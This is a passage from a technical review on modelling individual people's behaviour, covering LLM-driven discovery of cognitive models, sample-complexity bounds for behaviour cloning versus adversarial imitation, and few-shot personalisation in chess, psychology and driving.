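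LeGris and colleagues also measured how often the method finds the right explanation. They created 148 wrong answers by making known changes to correct programs. The method found a matching program for all but one of these answers, but it identified the right kind of mistake only 76% of the time. Some of the errors were mislabelling, since the classifier was right only 85% of the time even when given the true program. Almost all the other errors occurred because different programs can give the same answer. For wrong answers from real people, the method typically found two programs per answer.

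Reproducing an answer perfectly doesn't guarantee the right diagnosis, even when the true explanation is a small change to a known program. Diagnosis is probably harder with people, who may not have used any rule that the program language can express. LeGris and colleagues say their method identifies a rule the person may have applied, not how the person arrived at it.

### Searching for models of learning

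Psychologists have traditionally written models of learning by hand, as a few equations with a few adjustable numbers for each person. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, automated this work. A language model repeatedly rewrote candidate programs, and the search favoured those that best predicted behaviour. On a task in which humans and animals learn which choices bring rewards, the resulting programs predicted behaviour better than the best hand-made models for all three species studied.

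A search that aims only at prediction will also favour programs that score well because of a flaw in the test. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran a similar search with and without two safeguards. One rejects programs that break the logic of the task, such as those that use information the person didn't have yet. The other removes adjustable numbers that duplicate each other or hardly vary between people.

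In a planning task with 548 people, the search with both safeguards reached an average score of 221, where lower is better. Without the safeguards, it reached 158, although the score varied widely between runs. Up to 2.5% of the programs it then accepted used the choice they were supposed to predict, and up to 17.8% gave different outputs for the same inputs. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from programs that couldn't describe anyone's thinking.

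Valid programs can still imply different psychological explanations. In another task, 386 people chose repeatedly among three options, and the best option changed every 15 trials. In the standard model, people differ in how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. The program Kwon and colleagues found has a single learning rate, but the value of any option the person doesn't choose fades over time. If a value of 0.5 fades by 10% on each trial, it falls to 0.30 after five trials and to 0.10 after fifteen. If this program is right, people should be slower to return to an option the longer they have ignored it, which an experimenter can check.

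A correct new prediction is stronger evidence for a model than a good fit. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) describe a search for programs that favours simplicity as well as accuracy. The team re-analysed existing data and found that some of the programs' new predictions were correct.

Kwon and colleagues also compared the fitted numbers with facts about people that the search had not used. In the planning task, a number for how much a person thinks ahead tended to be higher in people with higher IQs and lower in older people, as earlier studies had found. The correlations were weak, at most about 0.2 in either direction, but there would be no reason to expect them if the number only helped the program fit the data.

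### When the difference matters

Jha and colleagues point to a philosophical view that a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways. On that view, a program that captured all of someone's dispositions would also capture their beliefs. But even then, the records show only the dispositions that the person's circumstances happened to bring out. Two programs can make the same predictions for every recorded situation but different ones for what the person would do if they learned something new.

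A delivery robot can use the crossing routine without knowing why pedestrians follow it. But advising a person, or predicting how they will react to a change, requires a different kind of evidence, which more of the same records can't provide.

LeGris and colleagues suggest measuring response times and eye movements. In their puzzle, someone who looks for the odd shape out would probably take longer when there are more shapes, but someone who always picks the rightmost shape would not. Asking people to think aloud can also help, although their accounts may be incomplete.

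The modeller can also change what the person knows. Suppose the doctor who stops after two negative results is told that the test misses 40% of diseased patients. If the doctor had been relying on the wrong error rate and wanted 90% confidence, they would now need six negative results in a row. If they had already known the real error rate and were content with about 70% confidence, they would still stop after two.

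## How many demonstrations does each method need?

Someone who overtakes a slow car twice a week produces about a hundred demonstrations a year. If a method needs thousands, a modeller can't train it on that person's driving alone, even if it works well on simulated robots.

In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning on small sets of demonstrations from trained programs. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, GAIL scored 3,614 with four demonstrations, slightly more than the demonstrator's 3,571. Cloning scored 51 with four demonstrations and 3,384 with 25. On a simulated humanoid, where the demonstrator scored 9,575, GAIL scored 10,201 with 80 demonstrations, while cloning scored 5,661 with 240.

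Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a task in which a robot arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, worse than moving at random (−43).

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, tested cloning and an adversarial method on Hopper with a single demonstration of 1,000 steps. The imitation gap, which is the reward that the learned policy loses compared with the demonstrator, was 2,543 for cloning and 33 for the adversarial method. With 100 steps, the gaps were 3 for cloning and 16 for the adversarial method. With 2,000 steps, cloning's gap grew to 6,241, while the adversarial method's stayed near zero. Compounding error explains why cloning gets worse as the task gets longer, but not how a policy can learn to hop from one demonstration that leaves out almost every situation the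 robot could meet.

### Bounds for a fixed number of situations

The simplest theory assumes S possible situations and that each of the T steps earns a reward between 0 and 1. The policy may follow a different rule at every step. The demonstrator is deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same situation at the same step.

A cloned policy then makes no mistakes in situations it has seen at that step, and has to guess in the others. The dangerous situations are rare but not too rare. For example, a situation that comes up once in 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 demonstrations. With S such situations, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one is of order S/N at each step and ST/N over a whole episode. A wrong guess can spoil up to T steps, so the imitation gap is of order

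min(T, ST²/N).

The bound includes a minimum because a policy can't lose more than all T steps. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) proved this bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* and showed that no offline method can beat it in the worst case. Their hardest example consists mostly of situations that each have probability about 1/N, where a wrong action leads to a bad state that the policy can't leave. A log doesn't show what the demonstrator would do in situations missing from it, and an offline learner can't try an action to see where it leads.

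Xu and colleagues analysed an adversarial method that minimises the total difference between the demonstrator's and the policy's frequencies for every pair of situation and action. They assumed that the learner knows how the environment responds to each action. In tasks where a mistake leads to a bad state with no return, the gap is of order min(1, √(S/N)). In the worst case, it is of order T√(S/N), again up to a maximum of T. With 100 situations and 50 steps, and leaving out constant factors, the three bounds are:

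| Bound on the imitation gap | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 50 | 25 |
| Adversarial method, worst case | 15.8 | 5 |
| Adversarial method, mistakes with no return | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Cloning's bound of 50 carries no information. Since the constants are missing, the comparisons matter more than the exact values.

Cloning's bound falls faster as demonstrations accumulate, so it eventually becomes the lowest. It drops below the adversarial method's worst case at about ST² demonstrations, or 250,000 here. In tasks with no return, this would take about ST⁴ demonstrations, or 625 million. Xu and colleagues describe a small change to the adversarial method that removes even this advantage for cloning.

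### How later steps teach earlier ones

Xu and colleagues explain the third row of the table with a two-step example, adapted here to overtaking. A driver passes two vehicles in a row, and each is equally likely to be a car or a lorry. The right action keeps the driver on the road, and the wrong one puts them in a ditch for the rest of the trip. In one of the two demonstrations, the driver passes two cars, and in the other, a car and then a lorry. Neither shows what to do when the first vehicle is a lorry. The lorry in second place doesn't help, because the policy has a separate rule for each step.

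Cloning has to guess what to do at a first lorry, so it ends up in the ditch on a quarter of trips. Each of those trips loses the reward for both steps, which makes the gap 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

For the adversarial method, let β be the probability of the right action at a first lorry. At the first step, every value of β gives the same mismatch of 1, because the demonstrations contain no first lorry at all. But at the second step, the policy is in the ditch with probability 0.5(1 − β), and the demonstrator never is. Adding up the differences in frequency over both steps gives

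mismatch = 1 + (1 − β) = 2 − β.

This is smallest when β = 1, so the policy learns the right action in a situation that no demonstration covered. The demonstrations show that the driver stays out of the ditch, and knowledge of the environment shows which action leads into it.

The same reasoning works at every step except the last, because no later step can reveal a mistake made there. An error at the last step loses at most one step's reward, so the bound doesn't grow with T. In a test with 20 situations and 1,000 steps, Xu and colleagues gave each method one demonstration. Cloning lost 998.9 of the 1,000 points and the adversarial method lost 0.7. The frequencies in that demonstration differed from the true ones by a total of 1,895, out of a possible 2,000. The adversarial method didn't need accurate frequencies because it only had to avoid the bad state.

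Hopper resembles these tasks because the episode ends when the robot falls over. The explanation also fits another of Ho and Ermon's results. A version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which has no neural discriminator, scored 3,572 on Hopper with four demonstrations. On this task, the advantage over cloning seems to come from practising in the environment and matching the results to the demonstrations, not from the discriminator. The discriminator mattered more on a four-legged robot, where feature matching did far worse than random movement and GAIL reached about three quarters of the demonstrator's score.

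### Habits without consequences

The adversarial method performs worst on tasks where actions have no effect on what happens next. Suppose a driver always signals before overtaking, on a road so empty that signalling changes nothing. It rains on half of all trips, but on only four of the ten recorded trips.

| | Rain, signal | Rain, no signal | Dry, signal | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
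| Recordings | 40% | 0% | 60% | |
| Policy that always signals | 50% | 0% | 50% | 20 points |
| Policy that omits one rainy signal in five | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20 points |

Both policies match the recordings equally well, so the adversarial method may learn the one that sometimes fails to signal. Cloning learns to signal correctly from one rainy recording and one dry one.

Cloning only has to learn what the driver does in each situation. Frequency matching also has to estimate how often each situation comes up, and the error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Cloning's advantage may apply more to Reacher than to Hopper, since a badly aimed arm in Reacher can still correct its course.

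Many of the habits that distinguish one person from another probably have few consequences. An adversarial method can learn from very little data that a driver stays on the road, but this doesn't distinguish that driver from others, because nearly all drivers do it.

### Log loss and shared rules

The T² in cloning's bound was long a standard argument for methods such as DAgger, which ask the demonstrator for help during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the T² disappears when the policy is trained with log loss (chosen to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions) and uses the same parameters at every step. Most modern systems meet both conditions.

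Let Π be the set of policies that the learner can choose from, |Π| the number of policies in it, and R the largest possible total reward. If the demonstrator is deterministic and belongs to Π, then with probability 1 − δ,

imitation gap ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The proof works with whole trajectories instead of single steps. If the clone and the demonstrator start from the same place, they follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same on the clone's rollouts as on the demonstrator's trajectories, so the demonstrations measure it directly. A disagreement reduces the total reward by at most R. The T² in the older argument came from starting with an error rate per step.

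With 100 situations, two actions and the same rule at every step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, so log|Π| is about 69. If R = T = 50, the bound, ignoring constants, is 3.5 with 1,000 demonstrations and 0.35 with 10,000, compared with the earlier figures of 50 and 25 for cloning. With a separate rule for each step, log|Π| is 50 times as large and the bound again grows with T², which agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' result.

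Foster and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, even a method that can question the demonstrator has a gap of order T/N. Questioning the demonstrator can still help on particular problems, but it gives no general advantage when the steps share one rule.

They tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes weren't worth more. The gap did not grow with episode length in these tests, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated policy. The steep rise that Xu and colleagues found on Hopper is consistent with the theory, because with a single demonstration the bound is larger than the total reward available.

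The condition that Π contains the demonstrator's policy is harder to meet. Foster and colleagues ensured this by giving the learner the same kind of network as the program it imitated, but nobody can do that when the demonstrator is a person. If even the best policy in Π has some error rate per step, the standard analysis again multiplies that rate by T².

### Demonstrators who vary

People don't always act the same way in the same situation. For a demonstrator who varies, Foster and colleagues' bound is of order

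σ√(log|Π|/N),

plus a smaller term of order R log|Π|/N, ignoring logarithms of N. Here σ measures how much the demonstrator's varying choices affect their reward. It is at most R/2, the largest standard deviation that a total between 0 and R can have.

Suppose a driver passes on the left either 30% or 70% of the time in each of the 100 situations, and the modeller doesn't know which. There are again 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies. With R = 50 and σ at its upper limit of 25, the main term is 6.6 with 1,000 demonstrations and 2.1 with 10,000. Reducing the gap to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many demonstrations from this driver, compared with ten times as many from a deterministic one.

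Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the slower rate in general. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the slower rate is inevitable if the demonstrator may be suboptimal, as people usually are. But if both sides are equally good, σ is 0 and the fast rate returns. Variation that doesn't affect the reward doesn't make the demonstrator's reward harder to match, although it may be what a user model should capture.

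### The size of the policy class and the reward class

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared the two approaches without assuming a small number of situations. Cloning searches a class of policies. Their adversarial method searches a class of rewards, while it learns from practice how the environment works. Write L_π for the logarithm of the number of possible policies, L_r for the logarithm of the number of possible rewards, and ε for the share of the maximum reward that the learned policy may lose. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the number of demonstrations needed is:

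| Demonstrator | Environment | Cloning | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | Random or deterministic | σ²L_π / ε² | σ²L_r / ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | L_π / ε | σ²L_r / ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | L_π / ε | L_r / ε |

Here the total reward lies between 0 and 1, so σ² is at most 0.25.

Suppose a taxi driver faces 1,000 situations with three possible actions in each, so L_π = 1,000 × log 3 ≈ 1,099. The reward is a weighted sum of 20 road features, and each weight can take ten values, so L_r = 20 × log 10 ≈ 46. If the driver doesn't always choose the same action in the same situation, the adversarial method needs about 1/24 as many demonstrations as cloning for any target accuracy.

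For a deterministic driver in random traffic, which method needs fewer demonstrations depends on the accuracy required. If the policy may lose 10% of the reward, cloning needs about 11,000 demonstrations and the adversarial method about 1,200. If it may lose only 1%, both need between 110,000 and 115,000, and for smaller losses cloning needs fewer. This is because cloning only has to match the driver's actions, whereas the adversarial method also has to estimate how often random events put the driver in each situation.

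A small reward class needs fewer demonstrations partly because it gives a weaker guarantee. The policy has to do as well as the driver only under rewards in that class, so it can still miss any habit that the 20 features don't measure. Li, Zhou and Zhang point out that with only one possible reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. The resulting policy would model the assumed goal rather than the driver.

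*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a result that is more useful for modelling behaviour. It covers inverse reinforcement learning with noisy choice and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, in an environment the modeller knows. The paper measures error as the KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution of whole trajectories and the model's. The part of this error due to limited data falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, even when the demonstrator's behaviour varies.

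This result holds even if the person doesn't fit the model exactly, whereas Foster and colleagues' main results require an exact fit. If no set of weights reproduces the driver's behaviour, the estimate still approaches the best available approximation at the fast rate. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/N, but this measure counts errors only to the extent that they affect the fit, so more data doesn't distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour.

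Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that cloning with log loss is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning in which the possible rewards are the logarithms of the possible policies. This supports comparing the two methods by the sizes of their reward and policy classes. It also means that inferring a user's goals has no advantage over cloning if the modeller treats every possible pattern of behaviour as a possible goal.

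*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) achieved the fast rate for an adversarial method that has to explore an unknown environment. After K practice episodes and N demonstrations, the method's error is of order 1/K + 1/N, even if the demonstrator varies. The method penalises large rewards and departures from a reference policy, which can be a cloned one.

The measured error includes these penalties, so it differs from the ordinary imitation gap, and the earlier lower bounds still hold. For a user model, some penalty for departing from a cloned policy may be useful, since the clone records habits that a reward would miss. But the theorem doesn't show how closely the final policy matches the person's behaviour.

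### What the bounds leave out for user models

Most of these bounds are on lost reward, but a policy can copy a person badly without losing any reward. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the right second action makes up for any mistake in the first. DAgger soon earns as much reward as the demonstrator because it can ignore the first action and learn the second. An offline method has to learn the complicated pattern, so it needs far more data. Someone modelling the demonstrator would want to learn that pattern too, so DAgger's needing less data would not help them.

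Foster and colleagues' analysis also bounds how far the clone's behaviour can differ from the demonstrator's. With probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions of trajectories is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and limits the error in any prediction about whole trajectories. For the driver whose left-hand share is either 30% or 70% in each of 100 situations, and with δ = 0.05, the clone's probability for any set of trajectories is wrong by at most about 0.4 with 1,000 demonstrations, or 0.12 with 10,000. With the hundred demonstrations that a driver might produce in a year, the bound rules out almost nothing. Real models often do better than such bounds, but the modeller has to test them to show it.

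An average over trajectories can also hide large errors in rare situations. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a bound for each situation separately. It uses a cloned policy that adds one to the count of each possible action. If a driver either passes on the left or doesn't, and did so in seven of ten recordings of a situation, the estimate is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. The bound on the policy's error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times that situation appears at that step in the demonstrations. If only three of a driver's 1,000 recorded trips were in snow, the other 997 do little to show how the driver behaves in snow.

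The theory also assumes one demonstrator with an unchanging policy. Pooling 100 trips from each of 100 drivers gives 10,000 demonstrations, but they come from a mixture of policies. Using one driver's trips avoids mixing drivers, but that driver may learn the route or change cars, so the older trips may follow a different policy.

Most of the bounds also assume that the demonstrations are independent. Ciosek instead analysed one continuous recording, in which neighbouring steps resemble each other. The number of recorded steps the proof requires grows with the cube of the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes before the demonstrator's situation no longer depends on where they started. Doubling the mixing time multiplies the requirement by eight. Someone who works on the same document for weeks may therefore produce a long log with little independent evidence.

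Demonstration counts leave out how much a method practises in the environment. On the humanoid, Ho and Ermon's 80 demonstrations contained about 4,000 state-action pairs, but GAIL also used 75 million steps of practice. In theoretical work, Li, Zhou and Zhang list an earlier adversarial method for deterministic demonstrators that needs of order √T·S/ε demonstrations and TS²A/ε² practice episodes. With 100 situations (S), 50 steps (T), two actions (A) and an allowed loss of 10% (ε), these formulas give about 7,000 demonstrations and 100 million episodes.

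Better methods need much less practice, but they can't eliminate it. Li, Zhou and Zhang proved that when demonstrations are scarce, the number of practice episodes has to grow with the number of ways the environment might work. An environment that includes other people might work in a very large number of ways.

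## What helps when a person has given only a few demonstrations?

When a person has given only a few demonstrations, guarantees based on them are almost uninformative. A modeller with five recordings of someone has to find the missing information elsewhere. Some of it can come from other people's behaviour or from the person's own account of what they do. The modeller can also try to learn more from each recording.

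### Borrowing from other drivers

Suppose a modeller has recorded many drivers, who overtake on the left half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between drivers. A new driver then overtakes five times, always on the left. On their own, these five recordings suggest that the driver always passes on the left. But such a driver would be very unusual in this group, so five in a row is probably partly luck.

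A weighted average takes both facts into account:

estimate = (n × the driver's own share + k × the group's share) / (n + k).

Here n is the number of recordings, and k is larger when the drivers are more alike. If the group's average is m and the variance between drivers is v, the best choice is k = m(1 − m)/v − 1, or about 10 in this case. The estimate is then (5 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/15 ≈ 0.67, so five recordings move the estimate a third of the way from the group's average to the driver's own. Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it pulls the driver's estimate toward the group's average. If drivers differed more, with a standard deviation of 0.35, k would be about 1 and the estimate would be 0.92.

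In the first group, a driver's own share after five trips is typically wrong by 0.21, the group's average by 0.15 and the weighted average by 0.12. The driver's own share becomes more accurate than the group's average only after about ten trips.

Chess models show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with a Maia network, which predicts the moves of players at a certain skill level, and trained it further on a single player's games. They did this for several hundred players and compared each personal model with the Maia version for the nearest skill level. The table shows how often each model predicted the player's move.

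| Games by the player | Group model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personal training made the predictions worse, probably because the network overfitted. The network started from the group's behaviour, but training did nothing to keep it close to that behaviour. Few people can supply 5,000 games, which take about 1,000 hours to play. Fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, the source of the data, have played that many.

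### Fitting a personal embedding

A modeller can hold the model closer to the group by fitting only a personal embedding, as Personalized Neural Trees do, and leaving the rest of the model alone. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, used this idea to build Maia4All, which works with about 20 games:

1. Start from Maia-2, a single network that represents each of 11 skill levels by an embedding of 128 numbers.
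2. Choose 100 players with long records at each level. Give each of these 1,100 "prototypes" their own embedding, and train the network and the embeddings together on their games.
3. When a newcomer arrives, use a second network to find the prototypes whose play is most similar. A weighted average of their embeddings is the newcomer's starting point.
4. Freeze the main network, and adjust only the newcomer's 128 numbers to predict their moves.

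Tang and colleagues tested the method on 110 players who were not prototypes. These are the results with 20 games from each:

| Model | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia-2 with the embedding for the player's skill level | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with a personal embedding but no prototypes | 51.9% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's skill level | 52.5% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% |

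Without the prototypes, a personal embedding hardly helps, because Maia-2 was trained to distinguish only 11 groups. Training on 1,100 individuals makes the network respond more to small differences between embeddings. The full gain of 1.8 percentage points is about what earlier personal models achieved with 5,000 games. Players vary too much for any model to predict every move, which limits how large the gain can be.

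Fitting the embedding to 500 games instead of 20 raised accuracy only to 53.7%. Tang and colleagues also tried adjusting the whole network for each newcomer. With 20 games, this was slightly less accurate (53.0%) than fitting the embedding alone, and with 500 it was slightly more accurate (54.0%). As in the driving example, the group's influence on the model should weaken as the person's own record grows.

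The researchers simulated newcomers by hiding most of each test player's long record. A real newcomer who has played only 20 games may still be learning quickly, so their first games could be a poorer guide to their next ones.

### People unlike the group

Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for people who really are unusual. If the new driver always passes on the left, the estimate is only 0.83 after 20 trips and takes 90 trips to reach 0.95. The choice of group also matters. Accuracy fell when Tang and colleagues took all their prototypes from players of one skill level, whether weak, average or strong.

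Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tried to model 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. They gave each player a personal embedding in Maia-2, starting from the embedding for the model's highest skill level. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and it fell slightly for three players.

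They didn't use prototypes, which may explain the small gain. Without prototypes, Tang and colleagues also gained only about half a point for ordinary players, even with 2,500 games from each. But the starting point was also low compared with the 53.6% of strong online players' moves that Maia-2 predicted before any personal fitting. The two tests used different kinds of games, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the shared network probably suits champions badly. That would limit the gain, because an embedding can only select among ways of playing that the network can already produce. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also failed to get their usual gains in early attempts to model grandmasters.

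Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move accuracy is the wrong measure of style. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scaled from 0 to 1, to compare the mix of board changes in a champion's games with the mix the model produced. Adding a limited tree search reduced the average divergence from 0.141 to 0.101, compared with 0.046 for a champion's own held-out games. But the search also lowered move accuracy to 26.3%. They warn that the search may only have smoothed the mix of moves without bringing the model closer to the champion's style.

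A newcomer can also resemble none of the prototypes. Tang and colleagues tested their method on writers, with 100 prolific authors as prototypes and 30 little-published ones as newcomers. With about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each newcomer, starting from similar prototypes improved predictions slightly on average but worsened them for 8 of the 30. One of the eight was the sociologist Franz Oppenheimer, whose closest matches were the novelists H. G. Wells and Upton Sinclair. The matching network always returns a match, even when no prototype is a good one, so a modeller should check on held-out data that starting from prototypes improves predictions for the particular person.

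### Pretraining on many kinds of choice

Chess prototypes don't help with someone choosing between two gambles. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), drew on a much broader group of people. The Centaur model is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101. This dataset describes 160 psychology experiments in plain language and includes about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. The training penalised only wrong predictions of people's choices. It left the original weights unchanged and adjusted a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

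Centaur predicts a new person's next choice without being fitted to that person. The modeller only adds the person's earlier choices to the description of the task.

For their main test, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and measured the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. At these scores, the models typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, 56% and 57% respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

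They also tested it on experiments that were missing from the training data:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure: three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The last result is weaker than it looks. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept that format, giving every answer the same probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

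These averages also don't show how well Centaur adapts to one person. Part of its advantage comes from training on how people generally choose, and part may come from the person's earlier choices in the text. A user modeller could separate the two by removing the earlier choices and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Encouragingly, Centaur doesn't treat everyone as an average participant. When Binz and colleagues let it play a learning task on its own, its runs covered much the same range of strategies as people's.

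*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism that could produce the choices. On this view, the same approach would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human players of economic games much better (64%) than an artificial player (35%), as people did in an earlier study. This doesn't answer the objection that similar training could fit the artificial player's data as well.

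Binz and colleagues present a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of the mind, but *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur, as it stands, offers no path to such a theory.

### The person's own instructions

People can often partly describe how they do a task, and a sentence of description can replace many demonstrations. InterPReT (Zhu et al.) uses a language model to turn such sentences into a policy. ROTE similarly uses a language model to write programs, which it tests against 20 recorded steps.

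Suppose someone teaching a simulated car writes "try to stay in the middle of the road". The language model lists the quantities that matter, describes how they should combine, and writes a short program with adjustable weights. One of these programs set the steering to

0.30 × (sideways offset of the road ahead) − 0.40 × (angle of the road ahead) − 0.20 × (the car's heading).

The numbers are starting values, which training adjusts to fit the person's demonstrations. The policy is sparse, meaning each output depends on only a few inputs. A few laps may be enough to set three weights. An ordinary neural network would also have to learn from those laps which inputs to ignore.

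The 34 people in Zhu and colleagues' study all used a gamepad to teach the car on the same track. Half gave instructions as well as demonstrations, while the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary network. Everyone could test the car and keep teaching until they were satisfied.

The final policies were about equally fast on the training track, with average speeds of 51.5 for InterPReT and 49.6 for the ordinary network. The InterPReT group used less data, with a mean of 5,455 against 9,699. The paper labels these figures as numbers of demonstrations, but they are almost certainly time steps, since nobody could give thousands of demonstrations in half an hour. That would make them about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. The instructions didn't save time overall, as sessions averaged 36 minutes with them and 28 without, though this difference could be due to chance.

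InterPReT's advantage was clearer in new conditions. Its policies were faster by 8.1 on ten unseen tracks, by 8.5 from awkward starting positions on the training track, and by 11.0 when random noise disturbed the controls. All three differences were narrowly statistically significant (corrected p-values between 0.03 and 0.05).

Zhu and colleagues then retrained the policies on the same demonstrations with one part of the method missing. In one version, the language model wrote the program without seeing the person's instructions. In the other, it used the instructions only to prepare inputs for an ordinary network. Both did worse than the full method in every condition, so the benefit seems to depend on combining a sparse structure with the person's instructions.

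The study measured how well the cars drove, not how closely their driving matched their teachers'. Zhu and colleagues value the sparse structure partly because it lets the policy ignore imperfections in the demonstrations, but a user model may need to keep those imperfections. Someone who says "stay in the middle" but always cuts corners may get a program with no term for cutting corners. The instructions were also short, about 55 tokens per person, and the language model filled the gaps with general assumptions about driving that may not hold for a particular driver.

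When a person's description of how to drive conflicts with their demonstrations, InterPReT follows the demonstrations. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, the policy learns to drive slowly. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because people can't ask for better driving than they demonstrate. It is an advantage when the goal is to model the person.

### Asking for different demonstrations

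A few demonstrations can do more harm than good when they conflict with earlier ones. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, studied robots that learn from several people in turn. Their system compares each of a newcomer's actions with the predictions of five networks trained on the first person's demonstrations. If the five disagree with one another, the situation is unfamiliar and any action is welcome, so the action scores 1. Otherwise the score is

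1 − min(d²/λ, 1),

where d is the difference between the newcomer's action and the predicted one, and λ is a threshold, set at 0.4 in one task. Suppose the first driver always passed on the left, recorded as −1, and the newcomer passes on the right, recorded as +1. Then d² is 4 and the score is 0.

The newcomer first watches five examples of the first person's style. While the newcomer demonstrates, a light turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the steps score 0, the system rejects the demonstration and shows its worst parts next to a similar demonstration by the first person.

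In one experiment, a robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. After 15 demonstrations by one person, it succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people then added five demonstrations each, and Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate policy for each person. Average success fell to 30%. When the same four people gave five demonstrations with the feedback, it rose to 85%. Everyone gave the unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The effect was smaller in a simulated task where 16 people gave demonstrations either with or without feedback. Success was 13.3% before the new demonstrations, 9.6% after unguided ones and 15.7% after guided ones.

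This is useful for a robot that only needs one good way of serving an egg, but it removes the differences between people that a user model is supposed to capture. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first person making breakfast poured the cereal before the milk, the system would steer everyone else towards doing the same. A user modeller could instead use the score to find where a newcomer departs from the group and ask for more demonstrations there, since the group's data help least in those situations.

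In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from some demonstrators. People used a remote-controlled robot arm to insert pegs of different shapes into matching holes, guided by video from cameras on the arm. For the "blindfolded" group, software hid the shape of the hole, so they had to search for the right angle. The recordings kept the full video, and the researchers trained a policy on them with standard behavioural cloning.

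The policies trained on two shapes, a square and a star. The table shows how often they then succeeded with two new ones.

| What the demonstrators saw | Plus sign | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 20% | 17% |
| Picture with moderate noise | 96% | 79% |
| Picture with heavy noise | 21% | 54% |
| Picture with the hole hidden | 100% | 96% |

People who can see the hole turn the peg straight to the correct angle, which differs for each shape. People who can't see it have to search, and the same search works for many shapes. Under heavy noise, however, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the policies performed worse.

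Blindfolded demonstrations are longer, but the extra data doesn't explain their benefit. In a maze game, blindfolded players took 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for sighted players. The policy trained on sighted players still overfit to the training mazes when it was given enough additional demonstrations to match the total number of steps.

Zisselman and colleagues also proved an error bound with a term that grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of different tasks demonstrated and I measures how much information about the task the demonstrator uses. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. The argument holds only if the demonstrator can still solve the task, as the results with heavy noise illustrate.

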